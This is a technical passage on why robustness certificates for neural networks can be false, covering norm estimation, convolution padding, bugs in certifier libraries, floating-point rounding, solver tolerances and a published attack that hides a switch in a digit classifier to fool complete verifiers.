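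The error probably produced few false certificates in practice. Fazlyab and colleagues described LipSDP-Network as intractable for even modestly large networks, and they used the two variants that are still valid to compare their method with others on MNIST. They reported that LipSDP-Network's results were nearly equal to a lower bound, the norm of the product of all the weight matrices. This doesn't show that the results were accurate, because the product is 0 in the tanh network.

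The valid variants are slow too. According to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), methods based on LipSDP still scale much worse than multiplying the layers' norms. Certifiers for large networks therefore mostly use the product, which requires the spectral norm of every layer.

### Approaching the norm from below or from above

Power iteration estimates the spectral norm of a matrix M as the ratio ‖Mv‖/‖v‖ for a vector v. It starts from a random v and repeatedly replaces it with MᵀMv, rescaled to length 1, which turns v towards the direction that M stretches most. The ratio never exceeds the spectral norm, so the estimate is too low until the iteration converges.

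Gram iteration instead replaces the matrix M with MᵀM in each round, which squares the spectral norm. After t rounds, the algorithm computes the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and takes its 2ᵗ-th root. The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm, so the result is never below the spectral norm of the original matrix. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023) introduced the method as an alternative to power iteration.

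The matrix with 2 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has spectral norm 2. Starting from v = (1, 1), power iteration first gives √5/√2 ≈ 1.58. The next vector is (4, 1), and the estimate rises to √65/√17 ≈ 1.96. Gram iteration starts at √5 ≈ 2.24. After one round, the matrix has 4 and 1 on the diagonal, and the estimate falls to the square root of √17, or about 2.03.

| Rounds completed | Power iteration | Gram iteration | Error in the radius with power iteration |
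|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 2.236 | 26% too large |
| 1 | 1.955 | 2.031 | 2.3% too large |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 | 0.1% too large |

Power iteration converges quickly here because the matrix stretches one direction twice as much as the other. *How Many Power Iteration Steps do 1-Lipschitz Networks Need?* (2025), a post by Bernd Prach, examines a much harder case, a matrix that stretches one direction by 1 and all others by 1 − δ. A random starting vector lies almost entirely in the other directions, and each step increases the share of the top direction only slightly. With a suitable δ, the number of steps needed for a relative error of at most ε in dimension d is at least

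(9/(20ε))·ln((d − 1)/9).

For d = 65,536 and an error of 1%, the formula gives about 400 steps. In a network of 27 such layers, a total error of 1% allows each layer an error of only about 0.04%, which takes more than 10,000 steps per layer. A total error of 10% takes about 1,000 steps per layer. Simulations with random starting vectors gave similar figures. The formula is for the error in the largest eigenvalue. The spectral norm of W is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of WᵀW, so its relative error is about half as large, and roughly half as many steps are enough.

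Prach suspects that trained networks are harder for power iteration than these constructed matrices, though they may be easier. Training that uses power iteration to keep the norms small penalises only the stretching that the iteration detects, so it can push a network towards the matrices on which the iteration is slow. Many published methods run far fewer steps than the formula requires. Prach concludes that some may have overstated the robustness of their networks, but names no specific case in the post.

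A certifier can still use power iteration if it allows for the remaining error. Prach proves that after k steps the relative error is at most (1 + ln(1/t² − 1))/(2k), where t is the component of the starting vector, scaled to length 1, along the top direction. The value of t is unknown, but it is rarely very small if the starting vector is random. For a layer with 65,536 inputs, the error after 1,000 steps is at most 1.3% with a probability of 99.9%. If the certifier raises its estimate enough to cover this error, the resulting constant is sound except for a small, known probability of failure, which certificates from randomized smoothing also have.

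Gram iteration needs no such allowance, and its rate of convergence doesn't depend on how close the stretches are to one another. After t rounds, the result exceeds the true norm by at most a factor of d^(1/2^(t+1)). For d = 65,536, ten rounds bring it within 0.6%, and fourteen keep the total error over 27 layers below 1%. But each round takes more computation than a round of power iteration, because it multiplies whole matrices rather than a matrix and a vector, and for a matrix of that size the computation is huge.

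Fazlyab and colleagues point out that SeqLip, an earlier method for bounding Lipschitz constants, has to maximise over a set too large to search exhaustively. It uses a greedy search instead, which can miss the maximum and return a constant below the true one.

### Convolutions and what happens at the edges

Most image networks consist largely of convolutional layers, which slide a small grid of weights, the kernel, over the image. Such a layer is equivalent to multiplication by a large matrix with a row for every output value and a column for every input value. At the edges of the image, the kernel needs values from outside it. Circular padding takes these values from the opposite edge, while the more common zero padding sets them to zero.

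Circular padding makes the spectral norm much easier to compute. The Fourier transform splits the large matrix into many small blocks, one for each frequency that fits the image, and the norm of the full matrix is the largest of the block norms. Zero padding doesn't allow this decomposition, so one shortcut is to use the circular norm for the zero-padded layer.

The norm computed with circular padding can be too small for a layer that uses zero padding. Take a signal of three values and the kernel (−1, 2, −1), which doubles each value and subtracts its two neighbours. The layer's norm is 3 with circular padding and 2 + √2 ≈ 3.41 with zero padding, so a certifier that used the circular norm would report a radius 14% too large. The circular norm is smaller because the kernel responds most strongly to a signal that alternates between plus and minus, which does not fit on a circle of three values.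 The difference shrinks quickly as the signal gets longer. It is under 0.02% for 31 values, and for 32, where the alternating pattern does fit, the circular norm is the larger of the two.

Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen (2024), in *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings*, offer two remedies. One applies Gram iteration to the kernel itself, by repeatedly convolving it with itself, and so bounds the norm of the zero-padded layer directly. The other multiplies the circular bound by

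(1/(1 − α))^(1/2ᵗ), with α = 2ᵗ·⌊k/2⌋/n,

where n is the width of the image, k is the width of the kernel, t is the index of the Gram iterate (1 for the original matrix) and ⌊k/2⌋ is k/2 rounded down.

This correction factor itself seems too small. Its proof relies on a theorem in which α is twice the degree of a certain polynomial divided by n, but the printed formula leaves out the 2. A companion formula in the same paper, which bounds the norm for a large image from a calculation on a smaller one, has the same omission. The 3 × 3 kernel formed by multiplying (−1, 2, −1) with itself is a counterexample to that formula: the calculation on a 3 × 3 image gives a bound of 15.6, but the true norm on a 4 × 4 image is 16. Nobody certifies images that small, and at normal sizes the printed factor may always be large enough. Restoring the 2 would raise the factor from 1.04 to 1.09 for a kernel of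 width 3, an image of width 32 and t = 3.

Delattre and colleagues also compared the methods on random kernels with up to 32 channels and 32 × 32-pixel images, which were small enough to compute the exact norm. Power iteration's estimate was still below the exact norm after 100 steps. The direct method for zero padding, run for six Gram iterations, was the most accurate.

### Three faults in one certifier

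In 2021 Leino, Wang and Fredrikson published a training method for what they call globally robust networks, together with a certifier. The certifier computes the margin Lipschitz constants by power iteration. For each competing class, it adds ε times the corresponding constant to the class's score, and it assigns the largest of these sums to an extra output, ⊥. If ⊥ has the highest score, the certifier rejects the input. Tobler and colleagues found three ways to make the certifier's code issue false certificates.

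One fault is in the rescaling step of power iteration, which divides the vector by its length. To avoid dividing by zero, the code adds 10⁻⁹ to that length. This makes little difference if the length is near 1, but it matters if small weights make the length tiny. In a layer with a single weight of 10⁻⁵, for example, one step multiplies a vector of length 1 by the square of the weight, 10⁻¹⁰. The code then divides by 10⁻¹⁰ + 10⁻⁹ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁹, which leaves a vector of length 0.09 instead of 1. The next three steps shrink it to about 0.009, 0.0009 and 0.00009.

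Shrinking alone would not affect the ratio ‖Mv‖/‖v‖, because both lengths shrink by the same factor. The program returned 9.4346 × 10⁻⁶, which is 5.7% below the true norm of 10⁻⁵. This is consistent with the program also adding 10⁻⁹ to ‖v‖² in the final ratio. After four steps ‖v‖² is 8.1 × 10⁻⁹, and 10⁻⁵ × √(8.1/9.1) matches the returned value to four digits. In Tobler and colleagues' example, a final layer with weights 1 and −1 follows, so the margin constant should be at least 2 × 10⁻⁵. The program returned 1.887 × 10⁻⁵, which makes the radius 6% too large.

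An attacker can make this error far larger. Tobler and colleagues trained an MNIST network to 98.45% accuracy without trying to make it robust. They then repeatedly halved all the weights in the second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last. The two changes cancel, so the true Lipschitz constants stay essentially the same. However, the code uses power iteration only for the layers before the last, and its estimates there eventually became tiny as the weights shrank. For ℓ2 changes of up to 1.58, the certifier reported a VRA of 98.42%. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, all of which the certifier had declared robust. The network's real robust accuracy is therefore at most 13.2%.

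Someone could publish a network prepared in this way, and anyone who checked it with this certifier would get an excellent score. An attacker who controls only the initial weights can also exploit the fault, because it can persist through robust training.

The tie-handling fault does not depend on the Lipschitz constants. When the code computes the score of ⊥, it leaves out every class whose score equals the winner's, although it should leave out only the winning class. If all scores are equal, no competitor remains, the score of ⊥ becomes minus infinity, and the code certifies the input for every ε. Such an input lies on a decision boundary, so its true radius is zero. Exact ties are rare among natural images, but an attacker who knows the weights can search for an input that makes all the scores zero. Tobler and colleagues found such inputs for networks trained on MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small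 greyscale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10.

The third fault is underflow. Tobler and colleagues built a network with two weights, plus and minus 1.18 × 10⁻³⁸, the smallest positive number that single precision stores with full accuracy. Computing a Euclidean norm requires squaring the weights, and these squares underflow to 0. The certifier therefore computed a Lipschitz constant of 0, instead of about 2.35 × 10⁻³⁸, and certified every output for every ε. An attacker can bring an ordinary network to this state with the same halving and doubling.

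Tobler and colleagues reported the rescaling and tie-handling bugs as issues 8 and 9 in the project's public code repository. It is unclear whether the developers have fixed them. The underflow is harder to fix because it occurs as a result of the certifier using floating-point numbers. Tobler and colleagues consider the program good enough for training robust networks, but recommend using a verified certifier to issue the certificates.

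### What the verified certifier proves

Their own certifier uses Gram iteration and represents numbers as exact fractions. Dafny separately checks that the Gram routine returns a number no smaller than the spectral norm, that the square-root routine returns a number no smaller than the true root, and that the routine that combines the layers returns a valid Lipschitz constant for each margin. The final guarantee is that if the program certifies an output at a distance ε, every input that produces this output is robust up to ε.

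Each round of Gram iteration multiplies the number of digits in the exact fractions, so they would soon become unmanageable. After each round, the program scales the matrix down and truncates its entries to 16 decimal places. Truncation could lower the norm, so the program also bounds the norm of the removed part and adds that bound to the result.

The proof takes some facts as axioms, including that the spectral norm of MᵀM is the square of that of M, that the Frobenius norm is at least as large as the spectral norm, and that the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality (Hölder's inequality for the ℓ2 norm) holds. All are textbook theorems, so assuming them carries little risk. The proof does not need to assume that Gram iteration converges, because a poor approximation would only make the certificates smaller.

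In the underflow example, the verified program's result is safe but crude. The network's true constant is 2.35 × 10⁻³⁸, and the program returns 7.28 × 10⁻¹², which is too large by a factor of about 3 × 10²⁶. The square-root routine starts from 1 and roughly halves its guess each time, stopping when two successive values differ by no more than 10⁻¹¹. At that point the guess is still far above the true root. No useful network has weights that small, and the certifier correctly does not certify the tied output.

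For networks trained to be robust, the verified program certifies almost as much as the unverified one:

| Dataset and ε (ℓ2) | Accuracy | VRA, verified | VRA, unverified | Time to compute the constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.40% | 95.41% | 17 minutes |
| Fashion MNIST, 0.25 | 89.1% | 79.54% | 79.57% | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 57.7% | 35.95% | 36.17% | 19 hours |

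The small differences suggest that power iteration was nearly accurate on these three networks, and that the faults matter mainly when someone exploits them. But where only the unverified program certified an image, the certificate could still be false, or the image could be robust and the verified program narrowly missed it.

Once the constants are known, each certificate takes about 8 milliseconds. The more serious limitation is that the program handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms (constants added to a neuron's input). The best CIFAR-10 networks, which use other designs, had an unverified VRA of 78.1% at the same ε, more than twice as high. The proof also doesn't rule out the floating-point counterexamples that Murray later found. Murray also made Gram iteration orders of magnitude faster by running it in double precision and tracking the rounding error.

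### Networks whose constant is meant to be exactly 1

A designer can avoid estimating norms by building the network from layers whose norms are known in advance. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length, so its spectral norm is exactly 1. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this idea to networks with one to two billion parameters. It replaced convolutions with shifts, which move parts of the image data by one position and wrap around at the edges. A shift involves no arithmetic, so it preserves length exactly and adds no rounding error.

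The orthogonal matrices are harder to keep orthogonal, because every training step changes them. Hu and colleagues multiply each matrix by exp(A), where A is small and Aᵀ = −A. The exponential of such a matrix is orthogonal, but computing it is slow, so for the smallest updates they use only the first terms of its series, I + A + A²/2. For an update that rotates by an angle θ, this shortened version stretches vectors by a factor of √(1 + θ⁴/4), which is slightly more than 1. These updates are small enough that the excess is at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ each.

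Even this error could add up over thousands of updates, so after every epoch (one pass through the training data), Hu and colleagues use singular value decomposition to replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. If training ends with this step, the shortened series leaves no error in the finished network. Other designs lack this safeguard. For example, an earlier method that Hu and colleagues cite for comparison builds its orthogonal convolutions directly from a truncated series, so the certified network contains the truncation error.

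The remaining source of error in LipNeXt is rounding. The networks train in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only 8 significant bits, and few orthogonal matrices stay exactly orthogonal when their entries are rounded that coarsely. For instance, the matrix for a 30-degree rotation has entries 0.5 and 0.8660, up to sign. In bfloat16, 0.8660 becomes 0.8672, and the matrix then stretches every vector by a factor of 1.001. A hundred such layers would have a Lipschitz constant of 1.106, so certified radii computed with a constant of 1 would be almost 11% too large.

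This worst case arises only if all the errors point the same way and the weights are still in bfloat16 when the certifier uses them. In single precision, rounding errors are about 65,000 times smaller. A user can measure how far a network is from the ideal by computing XᵀX − I for each stored matrix X, where I is the identity matrix. The spectral norm of X is at most √(1 + ‖XᵀX − I‖_F), where ‖·‖_F is the Frobenius norm. Multiplying these bounds over all layers gives a constant that is safe to divide by, provided that the check runs in high enough precision and rounds upwards.

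## Output bounds that miss part of what the network can do

A Lipschitz certifier bounds how fast the margin can change, while bound propagation computes a range for each neuron's value. Bound propagation is sound only if each range contains every value the neuron can take over the ball. Ranges that are too wide reduce the number of inputs the method can certify, but a range that omits even one reachable value can produce a false certificate.

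### Intervals and lines on a network with two hidden neurons

One example is a network with one input x, two hidden neurons a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(1 − x), and the margin m = 2.5 − a − b. The certifier has to check the input 0.5 at ε = 1.5, so x ranges from −1 to 2.

Interval propagation starts with the pre-activations, the values that enter the ReLUs. Here these are x and 1 − x, which both range from −1 to 2. So a and b each lie between 0 and 2, the margin is at least 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5, and the certifier rejects the input. But the network is robust there. The neuron a reaches 2 only at x = 2 and b only at x = −1, so a + b never exceeds 2 and the margin never falls below 0.5.

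Linear bound propagation tracks this dependence. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) describes the version used by CROWN, the method at the core of α,β-CROWN. If the pre-activation x lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the upper line runs from (l, 0) to (u, u). For the range from −1 to 2, the upper line is (2/3)(x + 1). The lower line is αx, where α can be any value between 0 and 1.

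CROWN then works backwards from the output. Both neurons enter the margin with a minus sign, so a lower bound on the margin needs their upper lines (a neuron with a plus sign would need its lower line):

m ≥ 2.5 − (2/3)(x + 1) − (2/3)((1 − x) + 1) = 2.5 − 2 = 0.5.

The x cancels, and the bound is exact. In a deeper network, the certifier repeats the substitution layer by layer until only the input is left, then takes the worst case over the ball. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) likens the computation needed for one such pass to that of computing a gradient. Intervals need even less computation, but for a small example network in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025), they give an output range of −56 to 32, while the true range is −33.0 to 18.89.

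Each line is valid only on the range for which the certifier computed it. If the certifier used 1 as the upper limit for x when x can reach 2, its upper line would be (x + 1)/2, which gives 1.5 at x = 2, where the ReLU gives 2. The certifier computes the ranges for later layers by running the same procedure on the layers before them, so one range that is too narrow can invalidate the lines in every later layer.

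### What a missing constant does

Suppose a programmer forgets the intercept and writes (2/3)x for the upper line, which gives 1.33 instead of 2 at x = 2. The faulty lines limit a + b to (2/3)x + (2/3)(1 − x) = 2/3, although the true maximum is 2. The certificate for the network above still happens to be true. If the constant in the margin were 1.5 instead of 2.5, the decision boundary would be 1 away from the input, and the certificate for ε = 1.5 would be false.

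| Method | Upper bound on a + b | Lower bound on m = 2.5 − a − b | Lower bound on m = 1.5 − a − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Intervals | 4 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| Correct lines | 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Lines without intercept | 0.67 | 1.83 | 0.83 |

The error gets worse for larger balls because the slope of the upper line falls from 2/3 towards 1/2 as ε grows. The faulty bound on a + b therefore shrinks while the true maximum rises, and this certifier would certify the input for every ε.

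A mistake this crude would probably come to light in the first tests. The documented ones occur only under particular conditions.

### Faults in a widely used library

auto_LiRPA is the bound-propagation library on which α,β-CROWN is built. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, found two unsound relaxations in version 0.7.0 while comparing it with their own certifier for networks that read long texts.

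One of them concerns the function x². Its curve bends upwards, so the valid upper line on an interval is the chord, which connects the curve's two endpoints. On the interval from 0.5 to 1.5, the chord is 2x − 0.75. The library set this line correctly, but a later step, on by default and meant to make the bounds smoother, replaced it with the tangent at the midpoint whenever the interval did not contain 0. The tangent here is 2x − 1, which lies below the curve. At x = 1.5, the supposed upper bound is 2.0, but the true value is 2.25. The bound was wrong on 36 of 60 random intervals, by up to 1.0.

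The library also has a correct operator for squares, but uses it only if it recognises the exponent as a constant, and it doesn't for PyTorch's pow(x, 2). Xie and Alanwar avoided the fault by writing the square as a product, x·x. Squares occur in RMSNorm, a layer in many language models that divides a vector by its root mean square.

The other fault affects the exponential function, the sigmoid and tanh. The library calculates the slope of a chord by dividing the change in the function by the width of the interval, but to avoid dividing by zero, it divides by 10⁻⁸ whenever the interval is narrower than that. On the interval from 0 to 10⁻⁹, the exponential's chord therefore has a slope of 0.1 instead of about 1, and ends 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ below the curve. The same kind of safeguard caused the rescaling fault in Leino, Wang and Fredrikson's certifier.

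Such narrow intervals are common in networks that process long texts, because the effect of changing one word fades as the network processes later words. In one test on Mamba, a network of this type, 38,071 of the 45,696 exponentials had inputs in intervals narrower than 10⁻⁸. The computed lower bound on the margin was up to 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ higher than the margin of an input inside the ball. An error of this size makes a certificate false only if the true margin is that close to zero, so it probably affected few verdicts. But at ε = 10⁻⁸, the error was 62% of the change in the margin that the perturbation can cause, to first order. Xie and Alanwar's correction widens the interval to 10⁻⁸ before computing the lines, which is safe because a line that is valid on the wider interval is also valid on the narrower one. After this correction, 176 further checks found no violation, though Xie and Alanwar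 point out that such checks do not prove soundness.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, traced an earlier fault in the same library to average pooling, a layer that replaces each small window of values with its mean. The library's code treated the stride, which is the distance from the start of one window to the start of the next, as always equal to the window's width. With a width of 2 and a stride of 1, the values p, q and r produce the means of (p, q) and (q, r), but the library used a stride of 2 and so omitted (q, r). It therefore computed bounds for a different network and produced false certificates until its developers fixed the fault.

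Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each window, requires a bounding plane instead of a line. *CNN-Cert* (Boopathy, Weng and colleagues, 2018) gives a formula for this plane. For two values p and q between 0 and 2, the upper plane is 1 + p/2 + q/2. Checking it at the four corners of the box is enough, because max(p, q) minus a plane is convex, and a convex function on a box is largest at a corner. At the corners the plane equals 1, 2, 2 and 3, and max(p, q) equals 0, 2, 2 and 2, so the plane is never too low.

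### Bounds from sampling or gradient descent

Checking the corners is not enough for many functions. For example, LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network, multiply the sigmoid of one variable by the tanh of another, and the resulting surface bends in different directions in different places. Several tools therefore find the bounding planes numerically.

A numerical fit guarantees nothing about points that were not checked. Suppose a program looks for the highest line below x² between 0 and 1 but compares the line with the curve only at the two ends. It returns y = x, which is above the curve everywhere in between, by 0.25 at the midpoint. More samples reduce the error but do not remove it, because a line through two neighbouring samples a distance h apart exceeds the curve by up to h²/4. To make the bound valid, the program has to prove how large the violation can be anywhere in the interval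 and then lower the line by that amount. Lowering this line by 0.25 gives y = x − 0.25, which touches the curve at the midpoint and never crosses it.

*Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) follows this procedure for LSTMs. Linear programming fits a plane to sampled points, which yields "potentially unsound constraints". An analytical calculation over the whole region then determines how far to shift the plane. *LinSyn* (2022) extends this approach to arbitrary activation functions and passes the shifted bound to a separate verifier. Verification can be the hardest step because common SMT solvers do not support every non-linear function. *POPQORN* (2019) uses gradient descent to find planes for LSTMs. These planes also need a proof, because gradient descent stops at an approximate solution.

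No separate proof is necessary if every candidate bound is valid. For example, α,β-CROWN uses gradient descent to choose α, the slope of the ReLU's lower line. Any α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, though a poor choice makes it loose. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) does something similar for smooth functions. It approximates the curve with straight pieces, shifts them so that they lie entirely above or below the curve, and constructs its lines from the shifted pieces. Proof tools can also check bounding rules, as *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) and *TorchLean* (2026) demonstrate.

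### Rounding outward

Even correct formulas can give wrong bounds once a computer rounds the results. Imagine a computer that keeps three significant decimal digits, and a lower bound on a margin that equals

2 − 0.004 − 0.004 − 0.004 − 1.99 = −0.002.

With rounding to the nearest number, 2 − 0.004 = 1.996 becomes 2.00. The same happens in the next two steps, and the final result is 2.00 − 1.99 = 0.01. The certifier computes a positive margin and issues a certificate that the exact calculation does not support.

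With outward rounding, the lower bound goes from 2.00 to 1.99, 1.98 and 1.97, and ends at −0.02. The upper bound ends at 0.01. This range contains the true value, so the certifier correctly does not issue a certificate. However, outward rounding makes the ranges wider, and they keep widening as the calculation gets longer.

Linear bounds are harder to round safely than intervals, because rounding a line's slope up raises the line where the input is positive but lowers it where the input is negative. A certifier can handle this by storing a small interval for each coefficient. Smooth activation functions are also difficult. Programs can choose the processor's rounding direction for additions and multiplications, but exponentials come from software libraries that have their own errors. Xie and Alanwar rechecked most of their certificates with outward rounding and had to rely on measurements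 of their library's accuracy. In one group of experiments covering 61 networks, none of the rechecked certificates failed.

Rounding caused large errors in auto_LiRPA's forward mode, which computes linear bounds from the input to the output instead of backwards. Xie and Alanwar ran it on balls of radius zero, where the lower bound should equal the margin. On some recurrent networks, 23 lower bounds exceeded the margin, three of them by about 2.9 or more. Xie and Alanwar suspect that tiny differences between the upper and lower linear bounds grow at every word. In one type of network, the errors grew by a factor of up to 1.39 per word. At that maximum rate, an error of 10⁻¹⁶ would grow to about 200 over 128 words.

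Tsao and Talbot, in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, list DeepZ and DeepPoly among several tools that use outward rounding. DeepZ describes each neuron as a central value plus multiples of shared error terms, and DeepPoly gives each neuron a lower and an upper linear bound. Both are incomplete, and Tsao and Talbot warn that tools of this kind can lose the protection of outward rounding when they call an optimisation solver to settle the cases they cannot decide.

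Another verifier, PyRAT, rounds outward only when it runs on a CPU. Its GPU version relies on PyTorch, which offers no control over the rounding direction. The CPU version is slow because it has to keep switching the processor's rounding mode.

Tsao and Talbot's own program, JET, presented in 2026, treats verification as a continuous constraint problem. Every neuron is a variable with an interval, and every layer is an equation between variables. JET adds the condition that a counterexample exists and narrows the intervals forwards from the input and backwards from the output, always rounding outward. If an interval becomes empty, that part of the input region contains no counterexample. Otherwise JET tests the midpoint, cuts the region in half and repeats. It returns "unknown" if undecided pieces narrower than 10⁻⁶ remain.

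JET's outward rounding makes its answers trustworthy, but in a first test on nine problems, each with a five-minute limit, it solved only two and ran out of time on seven. PyRAT's CPU version solved one. Two of the small problems had counterexamples, but PyRAT's GPU version declared both networks safe. α,β-CROWN made the same mistake on both problems when run on a CPU and on one when run on a GPU. Tsao and Talbot had switched off the attacks that these tools normally run first to find counterexamples, and α,β-CROWN had answered every problem in this benchmark correctly in the 2025 competition. They attribute the errors to floating-point arithmetic but did not trace them, so an ordinary bug is also possible. NeuralSAT, which uses an optimisation solver, got eight of the nine right and crashed on the last.

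### Optimisation solvers

Verifiers based on mixed-integer programming leave the search to a general-purpose solver. For a ReLU whose input x lies between −1 and 2, Tjeng and colleagues' four inequalities become

y ≤ x + 1 − a, y ≥ x, y ≤ 2a, y ≥ 0,

where a must be 0 or 1. At x = 2, setting a = 0 would require y to be at least 2 and at most 0, so only a = 1 is possible, and then y = 2. Solvers usually begin by allowing fractions for a. The largest possible y then occurs at a = (x + 1)/3 and equals (2/3)(x + 1), which is the same upper line that CROWN uses. One more constraint says that some competing class scores at least as high as the original one. If the solver reports that no solution satisfies all the constraints, the verifier issues a certificate.

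Solvers use floating-point arithmetic and tolerate small errors. By default, Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, accepts constraints violated by up to 10⁻⁶ and values of a, the variable that marks a neuron as active (1) or inactive (0), within 10⁻⁵ of a whole number. This tolerance mostly leads to false alarms. For example, if the upper limit on a neuron is 10⁶, the solver can treat a = 10⁻⁵ as 0 and the neuron as inactive, yet still allow it to output 10. The verifier can detect a false alarm by running the network on the claimed counterexample.

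When a solver wrongly reports that no solution exists, there is no input to run through the network to check the result. To show that a set of constraints has no solution, a solver adds up multiples of them until the variables cancel and a contradiction such as 0 ≤ −1 remains. In floating-point arithmetic, the variables cancel only approximately. Suppose a term of 10⁻⁹·z is left over and the solver treats it as zero. This is harmless if z never exceeds 100, but if z can reach 10¹⁰, the neglected term can be as large as 10, and there is no contradiction. Gurobi also ignores coefficients below 10⁻¹³, so very small terms can disappear at an earlier stage.

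*Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) warned that three early verifiers, Reluplex, Planet and Sherlock, were not guaranteed to be sound because they relied on floating-point solvers. Sherlock's developers had already found several false results from Reluplex and blamed its arithmetic. Tsao and Talbot tried to demonstrate the problem in Gurobi with a system of trigonometric equations. Gurobi's solution was outside the interval that a rigorous solver had computed, but only by about 10⁻¹⁴. The example is weak evidence that such errors cause wrong verdicts, because Gurobi openly allows much larger constraint violations.

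Zhou and colleagues describe a clearer case from the 2023 verification competition. The verifier Marabou reported proving every property in a benchmark of vision transformers, and no other tool had found a counterexample. The organisers later established that Marabou's result was unsound because of problems in how it used an external solver.

### Fooling a complete verifier on purpose

In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues showed that an attacker can cause such failures deliberately. They mainly targeted MIPVerify, Tjeng and colleagues' mixed-integer verifier, which they tested with the solvers Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK.

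The attack uses a neuron that adds a huge number, subtracts it again and adds 1. The result is 1 or 0 depending on the order of these operations, as in Szász and colleagues' example, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³. The attacker can choose the order in the deployed network, but the order inside a solver depends on internal, often secret, heuristics. Zombori and colleagues built networks in which this 1 switches between two completely different behaviours, so the deployed network can make a switch that the solver's calculations miss.

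Zombori and colleagues tested 8,500 versions of a small network. Each version had a counterexample, but all three solvers reported every time that none existed. Weights this large would look suspicious to anyone inspecting the network, so they also built versions whose individual weights look ordinary. All three solvers still missed the counterexamples in at least 92% of cases when the huge number was at its smallest, and in every case when it was larger.

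They then hid such a switch in a classifier of handwritten digits. If one corner pixel is slightly brighter than normal, the network outputs the digit after the one it would otherwise have chosen. The required brightening is about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, well within the tested ℓ∞ distance of 0.1, so the real robust accuracy is zero. MIPVerify, with Gurobi, found adversarial examples for only 4.38% of the test images, the same percentage as for the original classifier.

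Standard attacks found many of the counterexamples. One succeeded on more than 30% of the images and another on more than 90%. With a more complicated trigger, however, both success rates fell below 3%, the same as on the unmodified classifier.

Zombori and colleagues also ran quick tests on four other verifiers. ReluVal, which uses intervals with symbolic expressions, correctly found the counterexample in the small network but could not process the digit classifier. Its outward rounding adds a fixed constant instead of an amount that grows with the size of the numbers, so the team expects that a network designed against ReluVal could fool it too. On the digit classifier with the hidden switch, Neurify wrongly declared all 1,000 images safe, but infinite and undefined values among its bounds suggest that it also has a bug. Nnenum was wrong on 180 of 980 images and left the rest undecided.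 RefinePoly, which combines DeepPoly with a mixed-integer solver, was wrong on 33 of 980, so DeepPoly's outward rounding evidently did not protect the combined tool.

As a defence, Zombori and colleagues propose changing every weight by a tiny random amount before verification, for example by up to one part in a billion. The two huge numbers then differ by millions instead of cancelling, so adding 1 has no practical effect and the order of the additions stops mattering. The defence has little effect on ordinary networks. Applied to the unmodified digit classifier, it left the accuracy at 98.11% and did not change MIPVerify's verdict on any test image.

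The sign of the difference is random. In about half of the cases it is negative, and the hidden switch stays off permanently. In the other half it is positive, so the switch still works and the solver should be able to detect it. When the switch worked, Gurobi always found the counterexample for the small networks. For the digit classifier, it found adversarial examples for 98.3% of the images when the weights changed by up to one part in a billion, but for only 75.85% when they changed by up to one part in a thousand.

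The switch may be off in the perturbed copy, so certifying that copy as robust does not show that the original network is robust. The examiner can repeat the test with new random changes, or certify the perturbed copy and require the owner to deploy it. Zombori and colleagues propose the method only as a defence against this attack and expect that others are possible. They also considered running the solver at higher precision than the network, but an attacker could then design a network whose own rounding errors change its behaviour, and the solver would not reproduce those errors.

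## Rounding errors that put a counterexample inside the certified radius

Zombori and colleagues had to build special networks to fool the verifiers. Ordinary rounding can also produce a false certificate, even if the theorem is right and the code has no bugs. The rounding error can arise in the certifier's calculation or in the network's execution, and the two cases need different remedies.

### When the certifier rounds the radius up

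For a linear classifier with margin w·x + b, the decision boundary is at distance |w·x + b|/‖w‖ from the input x. This distance is the largest radius that can be correctly certified, so if a certifier reports it with any upward rounding, the certificate is false.

Suppose a computer keeps three significant decimal digits, the margin is x₁ + x₂ and the input is (1, 1). The margin at the input is 2 and ‖w‖ is √2, so the true distance to the decision boundary is about 1.414. The computer rounds the norm to 1.41, then rounds 2/1.41 to 1.42 and reports that as the radius. The point (−0.002, −0.002) is about 1.417 from the input, inside the reported radius, and its margin is negative.

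Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, used these rounding errors in an attack. They move from the input straight towards the boundary by the reported radius. They then try many neighbours of the point they reach, replacing each coordinate of the perturbation with one of the closest floating-point numbers. The attack succeeds if a neighbour within the reported radius has a different class from the input.

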